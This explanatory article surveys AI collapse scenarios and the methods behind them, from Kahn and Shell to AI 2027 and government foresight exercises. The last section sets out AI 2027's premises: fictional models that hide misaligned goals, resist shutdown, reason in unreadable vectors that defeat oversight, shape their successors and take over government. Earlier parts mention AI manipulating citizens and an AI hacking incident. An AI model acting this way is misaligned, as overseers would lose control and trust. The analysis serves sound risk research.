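# Speculative scenarios of institutional collapse caused by AI, and their role in thinking about catastrophic risk

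## What these scenarios are and where they came from

In the study of large-scale risk, a scenario is a connected account of one possible future that explores causes and consequences, with or without a stated probability. Many recent ones describe artificial intelligence bringing down a government, an economy or a public service. One of the best known is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February. Written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, it describes two years in which AI took over office work and tipped the United States into a slump, with unemployment at 10.2% and share prices 38% below their peak. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices fell in the week it came out, and Bloomberg, in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), wrote that the dip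 may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". If the memo did move prices, it is an example of reflexivity, in which a published forecast or scenario affects the events it describes.

### Scenario, forecast, stress test and fiction

The label given to the memo matters because it determines what would count as a mistake in it. Bloomberg called it fiction, Citrini called it a scenario, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded to it more or less as a forecast. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the firm's sarcasm about anyone inferring future job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical posted on Substack.

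A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a given date, so people can compare it with what happened once that date arrives. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters predicted that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, used that error to argue that forecasts fail when people need them most. Probabilistic forecasts take longer to judge. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong, and only a long run of such forecasts shows whether the forecaster's 20% events happen about a fifth of the time.

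A scenario is a claim that certain causes could produce certain effects. Showing that one of its causal links fails would refute Citrini's memo, but a 2028 without a slump would not be enough on its own. The memo depends on a displacement spiral, in which AI replaces workers, their spending falls, and firms respond by automating more. Citadel objected that the owners of those firms would spend, reinvest or pay tax on the extra profits, which would keep demand up. If Citadel is right, the spiral fails as an explanation even if the economy does badly for some other reason.

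Stress tests are narrower. They calculate what would happen after a severe shock, whether or not that shock is likely. Bank supervisors, for example, assume a deep recession and work out how much capital each bank would have left. The result is wrong only if the model overstates or understates the losses that such a recession would cause. Citrini's memo is as severe as a stress test and gives plenty of figures, but it has no calculation that a reader could rerun. Some investors set worse cases beside a baseline forecast, as Aberdeen Investments does for the world economy in *Fog of war*. One of its worse cases is titled "AI eats all the jobs".

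Fiction doesn't claim to predict the future, so it can't be wrong about it, but it can mislead. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) points out that novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, and that they tend to give AI a robot body because bodies are easier to show. Avin also notes that audiences and critics seldom ask whether the work was a good guide. Avin is nearly as critical of experts, whose predictions about AI have also been poor.

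The best-known AI scenario fits more than one of these categories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a race to build superhuman AI, with two endings, but its stated goal is a forecaster's: "predictive accuracy". The team's modal year, the single most likely one, was 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, fell somewhat later. The title is therefore easy to misread as their central expectation. A co-author suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly or faster. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step scenario forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince.

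### The basic terms

Institutional collapse occurs when a government, market or public service loses the ability to do its basic work, whether quickly or slowly. It can happen without physical destruction. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes automated law enforcement that learns to drive down complaints by hiding its failures and manipulating citizens. The police still exist and their statistics look better every year, but they have stopped doing their job. A physical failure may leave an exclusion zone, an area that people are forbidden to enter or cannot enter safely, such as the land around a nuclear accident.

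Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a national or global scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, as an indicative threshold. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that kills ten million people is a catastrophe, but it is existential only if humanity never recovers. A story can easily move from catastrophe to existential catastrophe, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires separate evidence for what starts a failure, what spreads it, what would limit it and what would make recovery permanently impossible. Citrini's slump is severe but comes nowhere near making recovery impossible.

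Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The usual illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The system harms people because they are in the way, not out of malice, as the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) explains.

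Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes an example from Kalra and Boudreaux in which AI systems impose widespread blackouts on their own initiative to balance a power grid. Lesser incidents have already happened. *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo in September 2026, mentions that OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The incident was alarming but did not meet this definition, since OpenAI could still halt training of its latest models and did so for two weeks in August.

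Concentration of power means that very few people control decisive AI systems and, through them, a state or economy. This can happen even if the machines do exactly what their owners want. In Avin's brief sketch of such a future, a ruthless few command compassionless robotic armies and can tailor propaganda to every individual, so nobody else has any hope of revolt.

### From nuclear war to AI

The method developed in Cold War strategy. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. It sold 30,000 copies, according to the Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, and introduced the public to a subject previously confined to specialists. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes the book's series of hypothetical wars, with estimates of the casualties and accounts of how ordinary people would live and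 rebuild afterwards.

Kahn had no record of wars between nuclear powers to study. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes using scenarios as artificial "case histories" in place of the missing real ones. It also answers two complaints that people still make about AI scenarios. The first is that only a paranoid mind could think up such plots, and the text replies that planners have to attend to the ways things go wrong. The second is that scenarios lose touch with reality. Here the reply is that nobody uses them to predict, and that critics should criticize particular scenarios, not the method. This second reply is a little too convenient, since an account that can never be wrong is no use to a planner. But Kahn's approach did require a scenario to start from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it to behave as decision-makers plausibly would.

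In 1967 two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise that Kahn led at Hudson. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, describes the two futures the exercise produced. In one, growth and free trade continued. In the other, a "world of internal contradictions", governments regulated the oil industry and the big companies declined and died, which made it a scenario of institutional collapse for Shell itself.

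Shell's existing system looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. The company began trying scenarios in 1971 and, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), completed the first formal round that November. By Wack's account, the early set was a failure. It offered four consistent futures that varied the obvious uncertainties, and managers could not use them. It helped to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will follow downstream within days. Wack's team found a similar certainty in oil. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years under every scenario, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output.

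Wack said this work had prepared Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. That claim made scenario planning famous in business schools. But Wack had a stake in the story, and *Ghost in a Shell* treats the later legend as "mythologization". The archives also show that Shell passed its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, a use that Wack's account gives little attention to. Scenarios were therefore used to persuade as well as to analyze half a century before anyone wrote one about AI agents.

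Christiano brought the form to AI safety in a short essay in March 2019. He describes a slow failure and a fast one, in place of the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the slow failure, institutions get better and better at hitting measurable targets while people lose control over where society is going. Later writers call this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of on people. In the fast failure, AI systems that have learned to seek influence all stop cooperating at a moment of crisis, and recovery is impossible. The essay has no dates and hardly any characters. Christiano also conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", a caution that also applies to the much more precise scenarios that followed.

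In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year scenario of the near future. The *AI 2027* team admits that the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but it also anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. That record is a large part of why people took *AI 2027* seriously when it came out in 2025. But the 2021 scenario is a single forecast by one author, and its successes concern the technology and the politics around it, so it is little evidence about whether anyone can foresee how a government or an economy would fail.

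### Who writes them, and what for

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, writes scenarios partly to forecast accurately and partly to provoke debate, and has offered prizes for rival accounts. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that the team hoped to inspire many other people to write their own. Think tanks tend to publish several scenarios together rather than commit to one. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes five, including one in which AI capabilities level off.

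Governments also use scenarios like these to test policies. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five futures built from six uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each future and see what changes. A reader who missed this might take the bleaker futures as a judgment of how well the government is likely to cope.

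Investors want to know which of their holdings depend on an assumption AI could invalidate. Citrini ends its memo back in February 2026, telling readers they still have time to check.

People at AI companies mostly sketch scenarios as warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that large groups of AI agents might be only months away from being able to seize the internet, and that the damage could run to billions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times reported this alongside the suspicion that such warnings also serve the companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the laboratories recruit. That benefit does not make the warnings false, and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, was giving the same kind of warning without a commercial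 motive. Coxon admitted to finding specific scenarios very hard to convey.

### The dispute over detail

Supporters of detailed scenarios think that writing out the steps exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide. Kahn had already argued that a scenario forces the analyst to deal with particulars that are easy to avoid in general terms. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project applies the idea to policy proposals by trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better and seeing where the story stops being plausible. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. *AI 2027* adds that concrete claims let others check, years later, who was right.

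Critics worry that the same detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Under the conjunction rule, several events together cannot be more probable than any one of them, so adding steps to a story cannot make it more probable, though it may well make it feel more convincing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which defends exploratory scenarios, grants that some have become more detailed than the evidence warrants.

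In a scenario, a bank failure with a stated date and mechanism is less likely than "some bank fails", but the detail gives an economist something specific to criticise. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which AI models largely drafted under human review, recommends that planners prepare for AI futures without first agreeing on their probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. That is reasonable advice on whether to plan at all, but it is less help to an official who must choose between preparing for a bank failure and preparing for a blackout. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds only limited methods for assigning probabilities to such scenarios or ranking them against one another.

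## How a scenario of collapse is built

Nobody can yet rank collapse scenarios reliably by probability, so writers choose which ones to describe on other grounds, which depend heavily on their method. A team that combines a list of uncertainties will come up with different collapses from a team that writes forward from the present or has players act out the story.

### Combining uncertainties

In 2023 the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked with more than 70 experts to build scenarios for AI in 2030. They settled on five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and that nobody can yet resolve. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible futures. It then checked which outcomes could occur together, a procedure that foresight specialists call morphological analysis. One impossible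 pair of outcomes rules out all 8 futures that contain it. Thirteen futures remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The June 2026 update covers six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Labour displacement had been part of adoption, but how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects their jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. This allows 15,625 different profiles, so the five scenarios are a small sample chosen by judgment. Many themes carried over from 2023, but the team added one scenario with new themes, an economic boom in which people keep control of most tasks, to better balance risks and benefits.

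The scores let readers compare scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows (a capability score of 1), access to models is middling (3) and security is good (4). A fall in AI company valuations hurts growth in 2028 without causing a recession, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but access gets the highest possible score and security drops to 2. Attackers outpace defenders, and malicious use spreads. Open Frontier is therefore a better starting point for a story of institutional collapse, even though its AI is no more capable. But the comparison can't show that open access causes the damage, because several scores change at once.

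Take-Off comes closest to collapse. By 2030, AI systems have picked up concealed goals during training and have significant control over critical systems, but the scenario does not go on to describe a collapse. GO-Science expects government departments to work out the consequences by asking, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

The scenarios generally assume that adoption rises with capability, though the team concedes that highly capable AI could coexist with limited use. This matters for a collapse story because an agency that has barely adopted AI can be harmed by other people's use of it but cannot fail through dependence on it. The scenarios also omit any British policy response, so whoever writes the story has to put the regulators, courts and emergency services back in and explain why they fail.

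### What lies behind a two-axis grid

A simpler approach is to choose two uncertainties and combine their possible outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios this way. The first uncertainty is whether AI automates AI research and capabilities grow quickly, or progress levels off into narrower products. The second is whether a single dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete.

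The two-axis grid with four cells is a guide for readers. To build the five scenarios, each with two endings, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine parameters give 512 combinations. The team eliminated pairs and triplets that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped what remained into about ten storylines, and revised those with 20 outside experts.

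The team wanted parameters that were as causally independent as possible, so it removed "upstream" factors that mainly drive the others and "downstream" ones that mainly follow from them. It dropped public backlash and global recession as upstream, and job loss as downstream. That is defensible in a study of AI development, but it leaves no core parameter for whether a government or an economy still works. Collapse can therefore enter only later, when someone writes the story.

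The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not misused on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because [this outcome] is unlikely", so readers can't treat the share of bad endings as a probability. The rules also define a "narrow" American lead over China inconsistently, as under a year in one place and at least a year in another, which could change which combinations survive.

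The team initially assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. After outside experts suggested that rivals might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, the team included both endings in the final set of scenarios.

The ending "Decentralised mayhem" builds a collapse story from one cell, which combines gradual progress with many developers. An American company releases a capable open-weight model with safeguards against malicious modification. In December 2027 a research collective removes the safeguards without degrading the model. Hackers scale up their attacks, and ransomware overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and municipal governments. Officials then shut down thousands of compromised American servers, at a cost of billions of dollars.

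This story depends on a breakthrough in reliable AI agents, although the scenario it belongs to assumes that capabilities have hit a hard ceiling. The institutions in it also respond, with NATO expanding its cyber defence centre, the EU creating a cyber police force, and governments banning the open publication of large models. In the Centre for Future Generations' account, the digital world then starts to settle into a new balance, in which people trust less and stay constantly on guard.

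### A worked example

The same method works on a much smaller scale. Suppose a planner wants to know how AI could stop a benefits office from paying people. Two uncertainties seem important: whether staff can still decide claims by hand, and whether the office can change its software supplier quickly. The planner combines them into four cases and imagines the same shock in each, a faulty update that wrongly rejects some claims.

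| | Several interchangeable suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can decide most claims by hand** | The office changes supplier, and some payments arrive late | Staff take over while the supplier repairs the fault |
| **Staff can decide few claims by hand** | Wrong decisions continue until the office changes supplier | The office can neither replace the software nor manage without it |

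The bottom right cell is the most promising for a collapse scenario, so the planner assigns numbers to it. The office receives 100,000 claims a month. Software decides 95,000, and the 200 remaining caseworkers decide the 5,000 difficult ones, 25 each. The update makes the software wrongly reject 4% of its claims, or 3,800 a month. Everyone affected appeals, and an appeal takes a caseworker as long as a claim. The caseworkers now receive 8,800 cases a month but have time for only 5,000, so the queue grows by 3,800 a month.

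Managers consider switching the software off, but without it staff could decide only one claim in twenty, so the managers leave it running until it can be repaired. After six months, the backlog is 22,800 cases. A court then orders the office to stop rejecting claims automatically, and the office can no longer do its basic work. This happens without anyone attacking the office or any AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

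Other people can now look for weaknesses in the story. An engineer would ask why the office didn't go back to the previous version of the software. The planner needs a reason, perhaps that the supplier had withdrawn it, and evidence that suppliers do this and that customers can't avoid it. Otherwise the failure would last about two weeks instead of six months. An official might also ask why the office couldn't pay everyone provisionally and check later. These objections are useful because each one points to something the real office could arrange in advance.

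One weakness of the grid is that it doesn't show whether its two axes are correlated. If offices that rely on one supplier also tend to be the ones that let their staff go, the axes measure nearly the same thing, and two of the four cells describe almost no offices.

### Writing forward from the present

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, without a scenario grid. The project started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. The team had no particular ending in mind, and wrote the more hopeful branch only after finishing the first. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

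The scenario "AI 2027" mostly uses straight-line projections of computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. From 2027, the AI systems in the story speed up AI research itself, and by the scenario's own account such projections are no longer much help. It estimates that developments that year could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

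In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, according to the group's *About Us* page. The game starts in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group picked this moment because it is the last one that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but they get there in very different ways. In some, governments barely react and power passes to the leading company. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

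Anyone reading *AI 2027* as an account of institutional failure is relying on the part of the story that trends support least, because that is where governments lose control. Other people who start from the same position often reach a different outcome. The accuracy of the early part so far is a separate question.

Writing forward has an advantage over a grid because every event needs a cause in the period before it. But an early mistake affects everything after it, and redrafting makes a story more consistent without making it more likely. To find mistakes, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Most scenario authors do less than this, but bounties are more likely to turn up factual errors than wrong assumptions about how politicians behave.

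### Letting players decide

In role-play, people with conflicting aims produce the events. Avin surveyed ways to explore AI futures and judged participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising, provided they were realistic and grounded in data. That work led directly to a game called *Intelligence Rising*. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, players act as elected officials and their advisers in major states, or as technology company chiefs and their executives.

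*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of the game, which has four teams: two states and two multinational technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. The limit of two actions forces players to neglect some issues, as real governments do. Research follows a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which, and teams also have a budget and soft, hard and cyber power.

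The facilitators of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 reported that races to advanced AI were destabilising. They also said that players often negotiated international agreements which then came under strain, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The evidence is limited to the recollections of three senior facilitators, gathered in structured interviews, without comparison to games played under different rules. The designers wrote the technology tree, the facilitators decide what happens when moves conflict, and one stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The finding that races are dangerous therefore partly reflects the game's design. The players' behaviour is more informative. If people who know the risks still can't keep an agreement for an afternoon, a scenario in which governments cooperate smoothly needs an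 explanation of what is different.

Forty-three games is also a small number. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the agency, in which language models play open-ended war games with or against people. Using models as players could make it practical to repeat a game hundreds of times. The repetitions would show how often an outcome occurs in the game, which may have little to do with how often it would occur in the world.

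On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop hosted by a think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants received a background paper in advance and discussed its scenarios in groups. The five scenarios were based on how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. They ranged from a stall in progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence.

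The organisers chose scenarios that could bring out neglected risks, so the set is deliberately unbalanced. Participants could criticise a plot, but they didn't create it through their own moves, as players in a game do. They contributed mostly policy recommendations. One that directly addresses slow institutional failure is that governments should identify areas, or a share of automated tasks, beyond which they may need to limit AI so that people keep a real part in decisions.

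### Starting from the failure

Unlike *AI 2027*, which projects forward from the present, a premortem starts with a failure and works backward to its causes. The organiser asks participants to imagine that a plan or an institution has failed and to explain why. They usually write down their reasons alone before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The group then compares the lists and looks for causes that someone could remove in advance.

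In the benefits office example, one person might blame the faulty update, another the retirement of experienced caseworkers, and a third a dispute over the supplier's contract. The exercise lets a manager say that the project could fail, even if they would never say so in a planning meeting. It also helps in choosing the axes for a grid, since causes that appear on several lists are probably worth varying.

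A premortem produces a list of ways to reach a failure that everyone has already assumed. Participants don't have to consider how often the same office would survive the same update, so the exercise can't show that the failure is likely, and a long list of causes may make it feel more likely than it is. An organiser can partly correct for this by next announcing that the office came through well and asking participants to explain why. Citrini's memo, set in June 2028, has the form of a premortem. It starts after the slump and traces the causes backward, so it gives less attention to how the economy might recover than a story told in chronological order would.

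### Testing a policy with a story

Scenario scrutiny, an AI Futures Project method from October 2025, involves testing a policy by writing a plausible future in which the policy helps. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring their own interests for no reason.

The group gives examples of proposals that fall short when written into a scenario. A plan to "beat China" to human-level AI is incomplete because the author must also describe the year after winning, when China is still catching up and the winner must do something with its lead. Retraining displaced workers succeeded after earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can also learn the new jobs, those workers have no jobs to move into. Making developers legally liable for harm may help at the margin, but it does little in a story where a company must decide within weeks whether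 to rely on an AI it doesn't trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival.

The test also works on the benefits office. Suppose a minister promises that a human will review every automated decision. The 200 caseworkers would each have to review 475 decisions a month on top of the 25 claims that already fill their time. The promise might still be a good one, but the office would have to hire many more people to keep the reviews from becoming a formality.

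The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a story doesn't show which details its author is sure of, or which ones the argument depends on. Writing one can also make the author overconfident, because people tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The group compares it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint. A bid without one should probably lose, but a blueprint alone is no reason to award the contract.

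The AI Futures Project then presented its own advice as a scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because Plan A is a recommendation, events that turn out differently would not prove it wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list and a positive vision. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* treats it as a test of one claim, that if superintelligence is close, governments need a treaty on computing power and can't rely on voluntary promises from companies.

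Writing the story led the authors to change their plan. In an early version, the two countries agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. The authors then realised that a robust agreement would need technology to check compliance, and much of it didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and moved verification up their list of real-world priorities. They could easily have missed the problem if they had only called for a treaty in the abstract.

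It is less clear that Plan A passes on politics. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who admired the scenario objected that it seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The same reader asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal authority it already has. The reader was applying the group's own question, whether everyone is following their interests, to its plan. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on an online forum, another reader suspected that much of the text was too strange to persuade politicians. If so, the plan has a gap at the beginning, since everything in it depends on politicians acting.

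### Forecasts as scaffolding

Most of these methods use forecasts somewhere, if only to decide what AI can do by a given year. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single dates to plan around. It rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates for human-level AI and forecasts of economic impact as low in robustness. Forecasts can support the opening of a collapse story, where companies build data centres and models improve, but offer little support for the part where an economy or a government fails. That fits the way *AI 2027* changes character halfway through.

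The review also separates three moments that are easy to confuse in a scenario: when a capability first exists, when organisations use it widely, and when society changes measurably. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since companies can deliver software almost instantly. But if ministries in a scenario depend on a new model three months after it appears, the writer still needs to explain how they came to adopt it so quickly.

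Sarma and colleagues suggest using conditional questions to inform officials. A minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that figure, so forecasters should estimate the chance with and without the policy. The review also advises deciding in advance what would trigger a change to a scenario. For instance, if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

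### Preparing for many scenarios at once

Even a well-structured set of scenarios isn't enough for a government to decide what to buy. Britain's experience with pandemics shows the danger of preparing for a single scenario. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's preparations didn't account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments should ask which abilities would help across many futures.

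They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. Their library has 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Where several fit, they choose the most severe.

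For each capability in each scenario, raters then decide whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can choose which rule to apply to the results. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects.

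Raters had time to score only 13 of 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, so the figures are illustrations, but they suggest how the method could be useful. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on them before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counts only measures able to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system qualified in 32%. Raters thought that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once.

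Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British scenarios for describing possible worlds without focusing on what the government must be able to do. This is a little unfair, since GO-Science designed them as a starting point for departments to develop. The two projects are compatible because every scenario in the library could happen in at least two of the five British futures, though most suit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

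Under this approach, the benefits office would prioritise being able to pay people without the software. That would help after a faulty update, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy, and the office wouldn't have to predict which would happen.

Probability still enters this method, however, because when every scenario counts equally, a threat that appears in more of them carries more weight. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that the government drew from them. The paper acknowledges that choosing the library of scenarios is a form of weighting, and that the method doesn't determine when to invest. The kind of triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend could help with timing, provided that the slowest preparations start well before a trigger is reached.

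## Loss of control: the technical premises behind the story

The case for a government to prepare for a loss of control depends partly on whether AI systems could develop as these stories require. The company and the committee vote in *AI 2027* are invented, but its darker ending, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030, also requires several claims about machine learning to be true. Researchers can already test some of these claims.

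### The chain in AI 2027

The story starts with automated AI research. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to help develop better ones. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic research 50% faster than it would otherwise be. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

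For this to happen, AI has to replace researchers at nearly every stage, including the choice of experiments, before the work runs into diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power. "AI 2027" allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but this makes algorithmic progress only four times faster.

The pace then depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up grows. In a copy of the first half posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, people working alone are estimated to need about 3.5 years to get from an AI that can do the best coder's job to one that can do all of the best researcher's mental work. With AI help, the work goes 5 times faster at the start of this step and 25 times faster at the end, which cuts the time to about four months. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the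 step would take more than eight months.

OpenBrain also relies on each model to supervise its successor, because people can't keep up. They need several days to check the work Agent-3 does in one. The premise is that supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. In the story, Agent-3 can no longer follow much of what Agent-4 is doing.

Supervision also becomes harder from March 2027, when OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which carry far more information but which people can't read. AI 2027 says that, as far as was known when it came out, no leading company had done this with its best models. It adds that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story should be more optimistic. The switch away from English is probably the easiest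 of the scenario's premises to check as events unfold.

The next step is hidden misalignment. OpenBrain has a document of rules and principles for its models, but its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part concerns honesty, and where answers are hard to check, the training can't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and tends to do what looks good to its overseers. Agent-4 has a jumble of drives to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It understands that these conflict with OpenBrain's wishes and secretly works against the company.

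Agent-4 could arise only if its training were flawed, its aims lasted from one task to the next, and its many copies shared those aims. "AI 2027" offers this as a guess and acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

OpenBrain's safety team notices signs of trouble but nothing conclusive. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

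The race is political, but its urgency depends on the first technical premise, which concerns the speed of AI progress. If OpenBrain makes a year of progress every week, a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of ordinary research, and giving it up looks reckless. The committee can wait for better evidence if progress is slower.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the group's earlier assumption that one company would dominate. It gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. More rivals would probably add to the pressure to continue. There would also be several powerful AI systems with different aims, so control might not pass to any one of them.

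In the original, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. This assumes that OpenBrain's staff can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, but that Agent-4 can do it within a couple of months because it has 300,000 superhuman researchers. That could be true, but it implies that enough good research can solve the problem, in which case people might also solve it with more time or with help from an AI they could trust.

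Agent-5 then wins over the government by being extremely useful, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. "AI 2027" deliberately doesn't assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and suggests the plot would hold together even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the technology more believable, but the plot then requires that no court, legislature or agency can refuse in time.

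In the scenario, people probably lose their last plausible chance of staying in control in December 2027, during a holiday season of soaring output and friendlier politics. The killing comes in mid-2030. In between, medicine improves, poverty ends and leaders keep up the appearance of leading. Government has collapsed in that it can no longer govern, but most citizens wouldn't notice from the services they receive.

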